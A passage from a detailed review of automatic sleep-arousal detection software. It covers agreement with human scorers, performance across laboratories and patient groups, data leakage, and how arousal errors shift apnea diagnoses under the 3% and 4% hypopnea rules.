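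The arousals it marked were also longer, with a median of 9.0 seconds against 6.9 for human marks. The longer marks in its training data are a simpler explanation for this than Pitkänen and colleagues' suggestion that it may detect subtle changes at the edges of an arousal that people overlook.

To study false and missed arousals, the researchers again grouped the human marks into clusters and checked which ones the detector had found. Their counts can be sorted by the sleep stage that most scorers had chosen:

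| | Majority-backed arousals found | Majority-backed arousals missed | Detections without a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 492 | 85 (15%) | 347 (41%) |
| N1, N2 and N3 | 2,688 | 823 (23%) | 990 (27%) |
| REM | 856 | 168 (16%) | 324 (27%) |
| Total | 4,036 | 1,076 (21%) | 1,661 (29%) |

The third column shows percentages of all majority-backed arousals, and the last column shows percentages of everything the detector found.

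About two thirds of the 1,661 detections without a majority had the support of two to four of the ten scorers, so calling them false is debatable. Roughly 270 had the support of one scorer, and 295 had none. Those 295 are the most likely to be false alarms, but all ten scorers could have missed a faint arousal, and the study does not report whether experts re-examined them.

The 1,076 missed arousals are more clearly errors, since at least five people had marked each one. They tended to be fainter than those the detector found. In non-REM sleep, for example, their median power above 16 Hz was 16 units, compared with 23 for the detected arousals that most scorers had marked. The scorers may have recognised some of the missed arousals from signals that the detector doesn't use, such as leg movements or a second EEG channel.

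In non-REM sleep, detections without majority support among the scorers contained as much fast activity as those with it, but only about a quarter of the theta power. The detector apparently marks an arousal based on a burst of fast activity alone, while scorers are more likely to mark one when slower waves accompany the burst. Muscle activity that leaks into the EEG would also produce this pattern, but the researchers did not check how often that happened.

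The detector agreed least with the majority of scorers in epochs that most had staged as wake, where its kappa was 0.52, compared with 0.59 to 0.64 in the sleep stages. In these wake epochs, a sleeper often stirs and then wakes up. Pitkänen and colleagues offer two explanations: fast activity is normal in wakefulness, which makes an arousal hard to tell from its background, and scorers marked the training data before the AASM clarified that an arousal leading directly into wakefulness may count.

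The first explanation fits the table better. A detector that had learned to ignore arousals before waking should miss many of them, but this one missed a smaller share in wake epochs than in any other group. Instead, it marked too many arousals. The marks that lacked support from a majority of scorers had the strongest fast activity of all, so the detector was probably reacting to signal strength, while the scorers also considered whether the patient had been asleep.

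AJMC's news report on the study, *Deep Learning Model Matches Expert Agreement in Sleep Arousal Scoring* (2026), interprets the errors more favorably. It notes that 89.1% of the clusters the detector missed had only minority support, and infers that the detector struggles with the same ambiguous cases as people. This is partly true, but the percentage exaggerates it because two thirds of all 15,304 clusters had only minority support. Even a program that picked clusters at random would have missed mostly doubtful ones. The detector also missed about one in five majority-backed arousals, which is a better measure of what a clinic would lose.

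### Somnolyzer and "non-inferior"

Ross and colleagues state that validation studies found Somnolyzer, the Philips autoscoring software, non-inferior to expert scoring for the arousal index, the AHI and sleep stages. The group consists largely of Philips researchers.

In one validation study, four technologists independently scored each of 97 routine recordings from three sleep laboratories. About a third of the recordings were diagnostic nights. In another third, patients slept with a device that treats apnea by blowing air into the airway, and in the rest they started using it partway through the night. These recordings are closer to a clinic's daily work than recordings of healthy volunteers would be.

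To test whether software is "non-inferior" to human scorers, researchers decide in advance how much worse it may be, then check whether it stays within that margin. Suppose scorers agree with one another at an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.70 and the margin is 0.10. If the software's ICC is 0.05 lower, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.09 lower, it counts as non-inferior even though it is worse than the scorers across the whole interval.

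The non-inferiority margin matters as much as the finding of non-inferiority, but Ross and colleagues cite the finding without the margin. The level of agreement between human scorers also matters. They quote intraclass correlation coefficients between scorers of 0.52 to 0.80 for arousals, with outliers as low as 0.09. Software can be non-inferior to scorers at the lower end of that range and still give many patients a misleading arousal index.

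### Is this human-level performance?

The four studies support calling software "human-level" if that means it agrees with scorers about as well as they agree with each other, at least for the kinds of recordings the studies used. Agreement figures can't establish that a detector which beats the scorers' median is more accurate than they are, because a program can achieve higher agreement simply by scoring close to their average.

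The ten-scorer results can illustrate this. An ICC of 0.59 between two scorers corresponds to a patient variance of 59 and a scoring variance of 41. Now replace one of the two with a program that always reports the average index of a very large group of such scorers. The program adds no scoring variance of its own, so the average for the pair falls from 41 to 20.5:

ICC = 59 / (59 + 20.5) = 0.74

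This hypothetical program would score much higher than the human pairs, even though it has no information that the scorers lack. If they all tended to overlook faint arousals, it would miss them too. Pitkänen and colleagues' detector scored 0.66, which is between a typical scorer and the hypothetical program.

Brink-Kjaer and colleagues explain that their network learned to approximate the average decision of the technicians who marked its training data. This average removes most of each technician's lapses and odd habits, which benefits patients. But another group of technicians may have a different average.

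The comparison groups also slightly favour the software. Ten scorers make 45 pairs, and one very unusual scorer is in nine of them (20%) but in only one of the detector's ten pairs (10%). With two unusual scorers, the shares rise to 38% and 20%. Outliers therefore lower the human median more than the detector's. Pitkänen and colleagues acknowledge that the unequal groups prevent a direct comparison, and the detector's lead of 0.04 in F1 is small enough for this imbalance to matter.

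In each of the three studies that published individual results against a shared reference, at least one human scorer did better than the software, although technician G's lead over the Multimodal Arousal Detector was only 0.01. Groups did even better. The crowd's kappa with the expert panel was 0.83, compared with 0.45 for CAISR, and Tripathi and colleagues conclude that neither software nor a single technician can yet replace a consensus.

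The human reference is sometimes wrong. Brink-Kjaer and colleagues reviewed the recordings on which their detector did worst in their larger test, and found that in some, most arousals were unmarked or the marks seemed random. An unusually high score can also be a warning sign. A 2012 detector had an F1 of 0.87, while the best technician in Brink-Kjaer and colleagues' own study reached only 0.71 against other scorers. The 2012 detector was trained and tested on one person's marks, and they suspect that it had learned that person's habits.

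A detector can also be tested on whether its output predicts something that no scorer decides. Brink-Kjaer and colleagues did this using 1,447 recordings from people who had also taken a daytime nap test, which measures how quickly someone falls asleep. Each doubling of the detector's arousal index was associated with falling asleep 40 seconds sooner, after adjustment for age, sex, weight, recent sleep and time awake during the night. There was no clear link without the adjustment for time awake.

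This is modest evidence that the detector measures something relevant to sleepiness. Its index in this analysis counted longer awakenings as well as arousals, so it was not the usual arousal index. The recordings also lacked a full set of human arousal marks, and the test could not show whether a technician's index would have predicted sleepiness better or worse.

In clinics, one technologist usually scores each patient's night, rather than a panel of five experts or a crowd of thousands, so one technologist is the right standard for software that would take over the task. If a program agrees with other scorers as well as that technologist does, the average report should be no less accurate than before, and the score will no longer depend on who was on duty.

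This is convincing evidence of average accuracy, but it is less reassuring about the pattern of errors. When some technicians score too many arousals and others too few, their errors partly cancel out across a laboratory's patients, whereas a program's errors tend in the same direction every time. If a laboratory replaced someone like Tripathi and colleagues' technician 2 with CAISR, arousals would immediately be scored in about twice as many epochs, and its patients would appear to sleep worse even though their sleep had not changed.

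The reply also assumes that the software has been tested on the patients who will depend on it. Pitkänen and colleagues say that theirs has not yet been validated in clinical populations, and their published conclusion recommends it for use "in research environments". AJMC quotes the same sentence as "in clinical and research environments" and lists the paper under a slightly different title, so it may have worked from an earlier version. The difference matters to anyone who knows the study only from the news, because the detector has not been tested on the severe and complicated cases that sleep clinics see every week. The 50 people in Iceland had a median AHI of 9, which is mild sleep apnea.

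## Performance across laboratories, equipment and patient groups

Sleep laboratories that follow the same manual can still produce very different recordings and marks. Brink-Kjaer and colleagues drew on four US sources whose equipment stored anywhere from 100 to 512 values per second. Alvarez-Estevez and Fernández-Varela (2018), in *Large-scale validation of an automatic EEG arousal detection algorithm*, tested a rule-based detector on 2,768 recordings from a hospital in The Hague and from the Sleep Heart Health Study. Most of these examples come from the two studies:

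| What changes | Example | How it can mislead a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | 100 values per second in some recordings, 512 in others | A signal with 100 values per second contains nothing above 50 Hz, so muscle activity looks weaker |
| Filters | The Wisconsin study's recorder removed EEG above 35 Hz, while the Cleveland Family Study's kept frequencies up to 105 Hz | Fast activity has a different strength in each trace, even if the sleepers' brains behaved alike |
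| Mains electricity | 60 Hz in the US, 50 Hz in Europe | A filter for 60 Hz leaves a 50 Hz hum, which can pass for muscle activity |
| Electrode placement | The Hague's hospital recordings compare a central electrode with one behind the ear, its home recordings with one at the back of the head | Alpha is strongest at the back of the head, so its size in the trace changes |
| Scoring habits | One scorer in the ten-scorer study marked three times as many arousals as another | A detection that one laboratory accepts is a false alarm in the next |
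| Manual version | Sleep Heart Health scorers used the 1992 rules, The Hague's the AASM manual | The detector follows the rules behind its training marks |
| Case mix | Median AHI of 33 in MESA and 9 in the ten-scorer recordings | Arousals are more or less frequent, which changes precision |

A change in case mix can lower a detector's score even if the detector works as before. Suppose a detector finds 80% of arousals and adds five false ones per hour of sleep. In patients with 30 arousals an hour, it makes 24 correct marks and 5 false ones, for an F1 of 0.81. In patients with 10 an hour, it makes 8 correct marks and the same 5 false ones, and F1 drops to 0.70.

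Poor signal quality may matter less than expected. Staff of the Sleep Heart Health Study had graded every recording by the share of sleep time free of artefact. Alvarez-Estevez and Fernández-Varela's detector agreed with the scorers about equally well at every grade of EEG quality. Agreement differed clearly only between recordings whose chin signal was clean for less than a quarter of the sleep time and those whose chin signal was clean for at least three quarters. However, the researchers had already removed 60 recordings that had no workable EEG or chin signal.

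### Different signals or different scorers?

A detector may do worse at a new site because the recordings differ or because the local scorers mark arousals differently. Better filtering or retraining can help with unfamiliar signals, but if the scorers just use a different threshold for what counts as an arousal, the laboratory has to decide which threshold to use.

To tell the two apart, researchers need recordings from both sites, and scorers from both sites who each mark all of them independently. The F1 scores might look like this:

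| | Marks by the training site's scorers | Marks by the new site's scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings from the training site | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Recordings from the new site | 0.76 | 0.66 |

In this invented example, new recordings lower performance by 0.02 or 0.03 and new scorers lower it by 0.09 or 0.10, so most of the loss comes from the labels. The two rows still don't separate the effects of equipment and patients. To do that, the researchers could record the same patients on both systems at once. They could also apply the new site's filters and sampling rate to the old recordings and rerun the detector, leaving the human marks unchanged.

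Choo, Mok and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system*, tested Neurobit PSG, a commercial program, on recordings of 86 patients at a Singapore hospital that had supplied no training data. The hospital's technologists and an outside scoring company each scored every recording. For the number of arousals per patient, the software's intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.31 with the hospital's technologists and 0.74 with the outside company.

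Both comparisons covered the same patients and signals, although the two sides used different viewing software. The two human scorings had an ICC of 0.78, so the software agreed with the outside scorer nearly as well as the hospital's technologists did. Some of the researchers worked for the manufacturer, but the low figure does not favor it.

The Hague recordings show a similar effect on a much smaller scale. An expert who had not seen the original marks rescored five recordings that the hospital had scored by hand. The detector's average kappa was 0.52 with the hospital's scorers and 0.69 with the new expert. Neither the new expert nor the detector used the breathing traces, which may have increased their agreement.

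### Detectors on unfamiliar databases

Alvarez-Estevez and Fernández-Varela also reran two of their older detectors on recordings from a source that had played no part in their development. The kappas are for 30-second epochs:

| Detector | Developed on | 22 recordings from The Hague | 26 from the Sleep Heart Health Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sleep Heart Health Study | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 2017 | The Hague | 0.78 | 0.41 |
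| 2018 | Both | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The 2017 detector's recall fell from 0.75 to 0.33 on the US recordings. To improve recall, the researchers adapted the detector to other sampling rates and mains frequencies and adjusted its thresholds to detect more alpha-dominated arousals. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the equipment.

In the large test, the 2018 version reached kappas of 0.56 to 0.60 and an arousal-index ICC of 0.77 to 0.79. A second human scorer, who rescored five recordings from each of the three test sets, agreed with the original marks at average kappas of 0.54 to 0.59. These results are encouraging, but the test was not fully external because the researchers had tuned the detector on small samples from the same two sources. The highest kappa also came from a set that the hospital's scorers had scored by correcting an earlier version's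 marks.

The Multimodal Arousal Detector's F1 fell from 0.79 on older men to 0.75 on the Cleveland Family Study and 0.70 on the unfamiliar Wisconsin study. Its recall stayed between 0.81 and 0.83, but its precision dropped from 0.77 to 0.69 to 0.62, so it marked about 5%, 20% and 32% more arousals than the scorers did.

Part of that decline occurred between two sources that were both in the training data. Four fifths of the training recordings came from the older men, so the network may have fitted them best. The Wisconsin recordings involved a recorder, filters and scorers that were not represented in training, and the scorers had marked only the start of each arousal. The detector also identified less of the wake time there (84%, compared with 92% or 93% elsewhere), which suggests that the arousal labels do not fully explain the decline.

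The same detector did much worse in a later study of narcolepsy, a disorder that causes severe daytime sleepiness. Pitkänen and colleagues cite an F1 of 0.57 in nine recordings, whereas the detector had previously averaged 0.69. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, even with so few recordings. In the comparison with nine technicians, the detector's F1 varied between recordings with a standard deviation of about 0.12. With that spread, an average over nine recordings should usually be within 0.08 of the true value. The low score could reflect the disease, the equipment or the scorer.

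### The Dresden study

Ehrlich and colleagues had access to the archive of a working clinic, which most developers lack. They used 3,423 recordings of about 1,700 adults, made between 2008 and 2020 in the sleep laboratory of Dresden's university hospital. The patients were 18 to 92 years old, and 40% were women. Disordered breathing was the most common diagnosis, at 73% of diagnostic nights, but the laboratory also specialises in narcolepsy, restless legs and parasomnias, which are unusual behaviours during sleep. Patients slept under treatment on 40% of the nights, and public datasets generally exclude such nights.

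The researchers required at least five hours of recording and an EEG sampling rate of at least 200 Hz, but they did not filter for signal quality. They used the scoring from routine care unchanged, with no second scoring and no record of who had scored each night.

They trained the same network design four times, on recordings from Dresden, the Sleep Heart Health Study, MESA, and MrOS, a US study of older men. They then tested each version on held-out recordings from all four sources. Each cell shows the F1 for events, followed by the median absolute error of the arousal index:

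| Trained on | Tested on Dresden | Tested on Sleep Heart Health | Tested on MESA | Tested on MrOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden | 0.74; 4.37 | 0.73; 2.18 | 0.60; 8.87 | 0.66; 9.78 |
| Sleep Heart Health | 0.71; 4.43 | 0.80; 1.71 | 0.71; 4.45 | 0.74; 6.49 |
| MESA | 0.60; 7.20 | 0.70; 2.86 | 0.81; 3.20 | 0.76; 5.62 |
| MrOS | 0.64; 6.72 | 0.74; 2.29 | 0.76; 3.99 | 0.80; 3.43 |

Comparisons are fair within a column, where every version was tested on the same recordings, but not along a row, where the recordings also differ in difficulty. All four versions had their smallest index error on the Sleep Heart Health recordings, including the three that were not trained on data from that study.

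In every column, the version trained on the same source did best, so local training data helped, but by very different amounts. On Dresden's patients, the Sleep Heart Health version's median error was nearly as low as the local version's, but a quarter of its errors exceeded 8.91 arousals per hour, compared with 7.72 for the local version. The MESA version's median error was much higher, at 7.20 arousals per hour.

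The training sets also differed in size, which complicates this comparison. After setting aside test recordings, the researchers had about 4,100 left from the Sleep Heart Health Study, 2,200 from Dresden and 1,400 from MESA. The Sleep Heart Health version may have performed well on the Dresden recordings because the two sources were similar or because it had more training examples. The Dresden version, although trained on clinical patients, had the largest errors of all on MESA and MrOS. Versions trained on either of those two studies performed well on the other, and both studies recorded older people on equipment from the same manufacturer.

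A new threshold would probably not have fully recovered the performance lost in transfer. The area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on the threshold, also fell on Dresden's recordings, from 0.71 for the local version to 0.61 for the Sleep Heart Health version and 0.50 for the MESA version. Ehrlich and colleagues attribute the losses to disagreement between scorers. That is plausible, but the signals and the scorers both changed between datasets, so their study cannot separate the effects of the two.

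Even in its own clinic, the Dresden version made large errors for some patients. The mean difference between its arousal index and the human one was only 1.53 per hour, but the standard deviation was 9.17, so the limits of agreement were about −16 and 20. The median absolute error of 4.37 describes a typical night better. The paper's overview table lists 2.18 for Dresden, but that is the Dresden version's error on the Sleep Heart Health recordings.

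Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether particular disorders caused larger errors by comparing each patient group with 100 recordings that had normal findings or only mild disordered breathing. They used Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average errors divided by their standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate, and positive values mean larger errors than in the comparison group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

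| Group | Recordings | Dresden version | Sleep Heart Health version | MESA version | MrOS version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disordered breathing, untreated | 379 | 0.22 | 0.43* | 0.63* | 0.69* |
| Disordered breathing, treated | 480 | −0.09 | 0.29 | 0.36* | 0.48* |
| Movement disorders | 121 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.50* |
| Insomnia | 161 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Hypersomnia, including narcolepsy | 64 | −0.30 | 0.18 | 0.72* | 0.46 |
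| Parasomnia | 116 | 0.13 | 0.46* | 0.66* | 0.73* |

The local version shows no significant disadvantage for any disorder, but this does not rule one out. With groups of 379 and 100, the 95% confidence interval around 0.22 runs from roughly 0 to 0.44, and it would be wider if some patients contributed two nights. Many patients also had more than one diagnosis. The researchers suspect that the small effects for breathing and movement disorders occur because these patients have the most arousals, and absolute errors grow with the number of arousals. But all four versions scored the same nights, so the higher values for the public versions must come from how they were trained.

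The local version's errors did not differ significantly between men and women. They differed across age groups in an overall test, but no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Ehrlich and colleagues conclude that their model has no age bias, though a safer conclusion is that they found no large bias.

### Evidence by patient group

These studies provide the least evidence for children. In young children, the waking rhythm at the back of the head is slower than adult alpha, and the slow waves of deep sleep are taller, so a network trained on adults may misjudge both an arousal and its background. Pitkänen and colleagues trained their network only on adults and think children need a separate model. The Multimodal Arousal Detector did learn from some children, because the Cleveland Family Study included participants from the age of six, but its F1 of 0.75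 for that study combines them with adults. A good test in children should be possible, because two people who scored 36 children in a study by Wong and colleagues, cited by Alvarez-Estevez and Fernández-Varela, reached an ICC of 0.90 for arousals.

Older people are well represented, with average ages of about 63 in the Sleep Heart Health Study, 69 in MESA and 78 in MrOS. Slow waves become smaller with age, which changes the background EEG against which arousals must be detected. Human scoring may also change with the sleeper's age, for reasons unrelated to the EEG. In *Validation of an Automatic Arousal Detection Algorithm for Whole-Night Sleep EEG Recordings*, the Basel scorers knew each sleeper's age and marked an average of 141 arousals a night in older people and 84 in younger ones. The Liège scorer, who did not know the ages, marked 79 and 63, and the software marked 193 and 208. The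 difference between age groups was not significant for either the Liège scorer or the software.

The Basel scorers may have expected more arousals in older people, although they also saw the full sleep stages, which the Liège scorer did not. The study of 35 sleepers is too small to overturn the evidence that arousals increase with age. But if expectation influences scorers, a network trained on their marks could learn the same bias.

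Some of the training data include few or no women. MrOS recruited only men, and about 11% of the recordings used to train the Multimodal Arousal Detector came from women. Women tend to have larger EEG waves, but normalisation should mostly remove this difference. The Dresden result is reassuring for a network trained on both sexes. Among the 35 sleepers in Basel, the software's agreement with the scorers also did not differ significantly between the sexes after correction for multiple comparisons. A more demanding test would compare the MrOS version's errors in Dresden's men and women, but Ehrlich and colleagues checked only the local version.

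Often the only evidence on performance across ethnic groups is that a study's sample was diverse. MESA recruited people from several ethnic groups, and Choo and colleagues' patients in Singapore were 67% Chinese, 21% Malay and 9% Indian, but neither Choo and colleagues nor Pitkänen and colleagues give arousal results by group. The Singapore study had only eight Indian patients, too few to measure a difference reliably. Ehrlich and colleagues had no information on ethnicity. Performance could differ because hair type can affect how well scalp electrodes hold, or because groups may attend different clinics with different equipment and scorers. There is no obvious reason why the brain activity of an arousal should differ.

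Neurological disease can make the scoring rule less reliable by changing the signals it depends on. People with REM sleep behaviour disorder lose the normal muscle relaxation of REM sleep, so their chin tone may rise without an arousal or already be high when one begins. Dementia can slow the background EEG, and epilepsy can add bursts that resemble a change in frequency. Some drugs have similar effects. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, increase fast activity and spindles, and many antidepressants can raise chin tone in REM sleep.

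The Dresden study partly addresses this. Its parasomnia group included patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder, and the local version performed far better on that group than the MESA and MrOS versions did. But the group also included patients with non-REM parasomnias such as sleepwalking, so the average could hide poor performance on REM sleep behaviour disorder alone. The study reports no separate results for dementia, epilepsy or medication.

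The 480 treated nights in Dresden provide substantial evidence about performance in patients on breathing therapy. The local version made no larger errors on them than on normal nights, but the versions trained on untreated volunteers did. "Treated" covered air pressure devices, mouthpieces and training to avoid sleeping on the back, so the result does not isolate air pressure therapy. The network used only EEG, eye and chin signals, whereas Pitkänen and colleagues' detector also needs nasal pressure. During air pressure therapy, laboratories usually take the airflow signal from the machine instead, so a detector that relies on the nasal sensor would receive a type of signal it was not trained on.

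### Confounding by equipment and age

A comparison between patient groups can mislead if the groups also differ in some other way. Ifat, Mridul and Bhuiyan (2026) examined this problem in *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database*, using an Italian collection of sleep recordings. They studied programs that identify a patient's disorder rather than mark arousals, but the same errors can affect both tasks.

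The researchers studied 94 people who were healthy or had one of four disorders. Nine of the 15 healthy people, but only 2 of the 79 patients, were recorded on a different system from the rest. A program could therefore recognise many of the healthy people by their equipment. After the researchers gave all signals the same sampling rate, filters and scale, a model could still identify which system had recorded a healthy person. Its score fell from 1.00 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two stricter corrections worked less well.

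Age was as serious a problem. The healthy people were 23 to 42 years old, and those with REM sleep behaviour disorder were 58 to 82. A model given only age reached a balanced accuracy (the average share of each group classified correctly) of 0.50, compared with 0.57 for the best model based on sleep signals. Guessing would have given about 0.20. The signals did carry some information beyond age and equipment. They were much better than age at separating insomnia from periodic leg movements, two groups with the same median age and the same recorder. However, those groups together had only 19 patients.

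The same difficulty arises in arousal studies. The older men and the Wisconsin participants in Brink-Kjaer and colleagues' test differed in age, sex, recorder, filters and scorers, so the gap between F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.70 does not establish the effect of any one of these factors. To test whether age affects a detector's performance, researchers should compare older and younger patients with the same equipment, the same scorers and similar arousal indexes.

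### One patient in both training and test sets

Data leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training. In sleep research, this most commonly happens when researchers split each night's recording into short segments and assign them at random to the training and test sets, so that both sets contain parts of the same person's night. Because the diagnosis is the same all night, a disorder classifier can then label test segments correctly just by recognising the person or the recording.

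Ifat and colleagues rebuilt four published classifiers and tested them on the same subjects with both kinds of split. Balanced accuracy was between 0.68 and 0.99 when segments were split at random, but between 0.18 and 0.42 when all of a patient's segments had to stay in either the training or the test set. All four classifiers lost more than half of their score, though part of the drop for one of them came from a flaw in how its code balanced the groups. The researchers' own models showed the same inflation. A flexible set of decision trees scored 0.45 with the split by patient and 0.88 with the random split, while a simple linear model rose only from 0.39 to 0.49, perhaps because flexible models are better at memorising individual recordings.

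Arousal detectors should be less vulnerable, because the correct answer changes from second to second and can't be inferred from recognising the patient. A network can still learn what one person's alpha activity looks like, or how strictly that night's scorer marked arousals. Alvarez-Estevez and Fernández-Varela point out that one early arousal detector was trained on a quarter of each recording it was later tested on. Another detector had its settings adjusted separately for each of two test recordings.

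Ehrlich and colleagues avoided this by splitting their data by patient. That was essential in Dresden because most patients had spent two consecutive nights in the laboratory, and a split by recording could have put one night in the training set and the other in the test set. Splitting by patient number does not always prevent overlap, however. In the Italian database, Ifat and colleagues found the same signal file under two patients and had to remove one of them.

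## How an arousal error changes a diagnosis

Most wrongly marked arousals do not affect the diagnosis. A false arousal during quiet breathing usually just raises the arousal index slightly. But a false arousal a few seconds after a stretch of shallow breathing can cause that stretch to be scored as a hypopnea, which raises the AHI.

### Two rules for a hypopnea

Both rules require the same fall in airflow but differ in what has to confirm the event:

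| | 3% rule | 4% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Oxygen falls by at least 3 points, or an arousal occurs | Oxygen falls by at least 4 points |
| Status in the AASM manual | Recommended | Optional since 2023 |
| Required by | – | Medicare and many commercial insurers |

According to *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* (2025), an AASM committee recommended the 4% rule in 2001 because an AHI calculated this way was linked to heart disease, though the committee knew the rule would leave out some patients who could benefit from treatment. The AASM changed its recommendation to the 3% rule in 2012. At first it required accredited centres to follow the new rule, but it later suspended that requirement indefinitely and asked centres to state in each report which rule they had used.

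Laboratories have remained divided over how to score hypopneas. AASM's *Hypopnea scoring initiative* describes a survey from around 2020 in which half of 512 accredited facilities used only the 4% rule and 27% used both rules. Among facilities that reported several indexes, only 11% said that using both rules added significant work.

The choice of rule also affects whether Medicare pays for treatment. According to Sleep Review's *CMS Revises Home Testing NCD*, Medicare covers an initial 12 weeks of continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP) for patients with an index of 15 or more, or of 5 to 14 if they also have symptoms such as daytime sleepiness or a related condition such as high blood pressure. In *Sleep Test Scoring and Medicare* (2019), the Medicare contractor CGS reminds doctors that patients who switch from a commercial insurer must meet Medicare's criteria too. A person whose diagnosis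 at 64 depended on counting arousals may therefore not qualify for coverage at 65.

### One night scored both ways

Suppose a patient sleeps for 6 hours and has 78 breathing events that count under the 3% rule without needing an arousal. The AHI is 78 / 6 = 13.0, which indicates mild apnea. The recording also contains stretches of shallow breathing with oxygen falls of less than 3 percentage points, which count only if an arousal follows.

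If 18 of the 78 events are hypopneas in which oxygen saturation falls by at least 3 but less than 4 percentage points, the 4% rule excludes them, leaving 60 events.

| Hypopneas confirmed only by an arousal | AHI, 3% rule | AHI, 4% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| 14 | 15.3 | 10.0 |

Moderate apnea starts at an AHI of 15, or 90 events in this patient, so the twelfth arousal-confirmed hypopnea changes the diagnosis from mild to moderate. If the patient really has 14 of these hypopneas and the detector misses the arousals in three, the AHI drops to 14.8 and the diagnosis is mild apnea. If the patient really has six and the detector adds six false ones, the diagnosis is moderate apnea. Under the 4% rule, neither mistake changes the number of events.

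A correctly marked arousal can still produce different results because the AASM manual does not define how soon it must follow a hypopnea, a period of shallow breathing. Pitkänen and colleagues (2024) point out this gap in a study where hypopneas with an arousal were among the breathing events scorers agreed on least. *Transformer-Based Sleep Stage Classification Enhanced by Clinical Information* (Chung, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that about 90% of arousals linked to disordered breathing occur within roughly 20 seconds of the end of a breathing event. A program that allows 5 seconds will confirm fewer hypopneas than one that allows 20, even if both use the same arousal marks.

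### Other routes to a wrong report

Respiratory effort-related arousals (RERAs) depend on arousals even more than hypopneas do, because an oxygen fall cannot confirm them instead. They do not count towards the AHI but towards the respiratory disturbance index (RDI):

RDI = (apneas + hypopneas + RERAs) × 60 / minutes of sleep

In the example, the 14 arousal-confirmed events are not hypopneas under the 4% rule. If all 14 qualify as RERAs, the RDI is 74 / 6 = 12.3. If the 18 events with smaller oxygen falls also qualify, the RDI is 15.3, the same as the AHI under the 3% rule. A laboratory that does not score RERAs would report only the AHI of 10.0. Some patients have RERAs and no other breathing events, so a detector that misses their arousals can make their breathing look normal.

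Staging errors change the AHI as well as the arousal index. The patient's 84 events in 6 hours of sleep give an AHI of 14.0. If the software wrongly scores 30 minutes of that sleep as wake, the AHI rises to 15.3, provided that none of the events occurred in those 30 minutes. Arousals rarely cause an error this large by themselves. An arousal that lasts more than 15 seconds can cause an epoch to be scored as wake, but it would take 60 such epochs to lose 30 minutes of sleep.

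Arousal errors can affect staging more broadly if the staging program uses event marks as an input. Chung and colleagues gave their program experts' marks for arousals and breathing events, which raised its average F1 score across the sleep stages from 0.775 to 0.802. When they trained the program to predict the events itself, the score rose only to 0.779. They did not test the program with marks from a detector, which would contain errors. Part of the gain may also have come from the marks showing when the patient was asleep, since scorers generally mark these events only during sleep.

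A false arousal next to a leg movement also makes the movement appear to disturb sleep, which could lead to treatment for a movement disorder, while a missed arousal can make a disruptive movement look harmless. Since version 3 of the manual, a leg movement counts only if at least part of it falls within an epoch of sleep, according to the AASM's summary of changes. If a long false arousal causes an epoch to be scored as wake, a movement entirely within that epoch no longer counts.

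The arousal index has no severity scale as widely used as the AHI's. Ross and colleagues treated an index of 20 or more as abnormal in one of their analyses. A detector that marks too many arousals can raise a patient's index above such a cut-off.

### Who has apnea only when arousals count

Three studies show how much a diagnosis depends on arousals. One, summarised by Physician's Weekly, covers sleep clinic patients with mild disordered breathing. *Sleepiness in obstructive sleep apnea* covers 3,326 people who did not have apnea under the 4% rule. *Role of arousal in diagnosing sleep apnea in atrial fibrillation patients* covers 88 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

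| Group | Result | Oxygen fall or arousal | Oxygen fall only | 4% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild clinic patients | AHI of 5 or more | 85% | 38% | 23% |
| People without apnea under the 4% rule | AHI of 5 or more | 67.6% | 40.2% | None, by selection |
| Atrial fibrillation | Severe apnea | 77.3% | 43.5% | – |

Arousals account for the 27 to 47 percentage point difference between the third and fourth columns. Among the clinic patients, also counting RERAs raised the share only from 85% to 88%. The atrial fibrillation study reports 31 fewer severe cases when arousals are not counted, but its second set of percentages fits 85 patients rather than 88, so missing data may explain up to three of the 31.

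The effect is smaller in a group that includes people with clear-cut apnea, who qualify under either rule. In a study led by Christine Won of Yale University, switching from the 4% rule to the 3% rule raised the number of diagnoses by nearly 13%, according to MDedge's *New hypopnea criteria ID unique OSA patient subset*.

*Arousal-based scoring of obstructive hypopneas* (Malhotra, 2021) reports that the people who gain a diagnosis are more often young, female and not obese. The 2025 study found that sex, but not race, influenced whether the choice of rule changed a diagnosis. Race might have mattered because pulse oximeters are less accurate on darker skin.

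The mix of events may explain some of the difference between the sexes. An apnea counts even without an arousal or a fall in oxygen, so the rule matters most for people who mainly have hypopneas. In *Sex differences in sleep architecture and nocturnal oxygenation* (2026), hypopneas made up a larger share of events in women than in men, by 5 percentage points in moderate apnea and 12 in severe apnea. The difference was not significant in mild apnea, so the mix of events cannot explain why more women cross the threshold of 5. Among the mild clinic patients, women were more likely than men to be obese, so the role of weight is also less clear-cut than the usual description suggests.

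### The dispute over counting arousals

In the AASM board's position statement, *Polysomnography for Obstructive Sleep Apnea Should Include Arousal-Based Scoring*, Malhotra, Kirsch and Kristo (2018) argue that breathing events can cause serious symptoms without a large fall in oxygen. They cite studies in which arousals predicted sleepiness better than low oxygen did, and one in which patients became less sleepy once their sleep was no longer broken, even though their oxygen stayed low. They recommend treating patients who have symptoms and an AHI or RDI of at least 5. They also say that laboratories that must use the 4% rule for an insurer should report the AHI under the 3% rule or an RDI as well.

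They also warn that as many as 30% to 40% of patients with apnea may go undiagnosed if arousals do not count. The study they cite looked at lean patients already known to have apnea, so the share in an ordinary clinic is probably lower.

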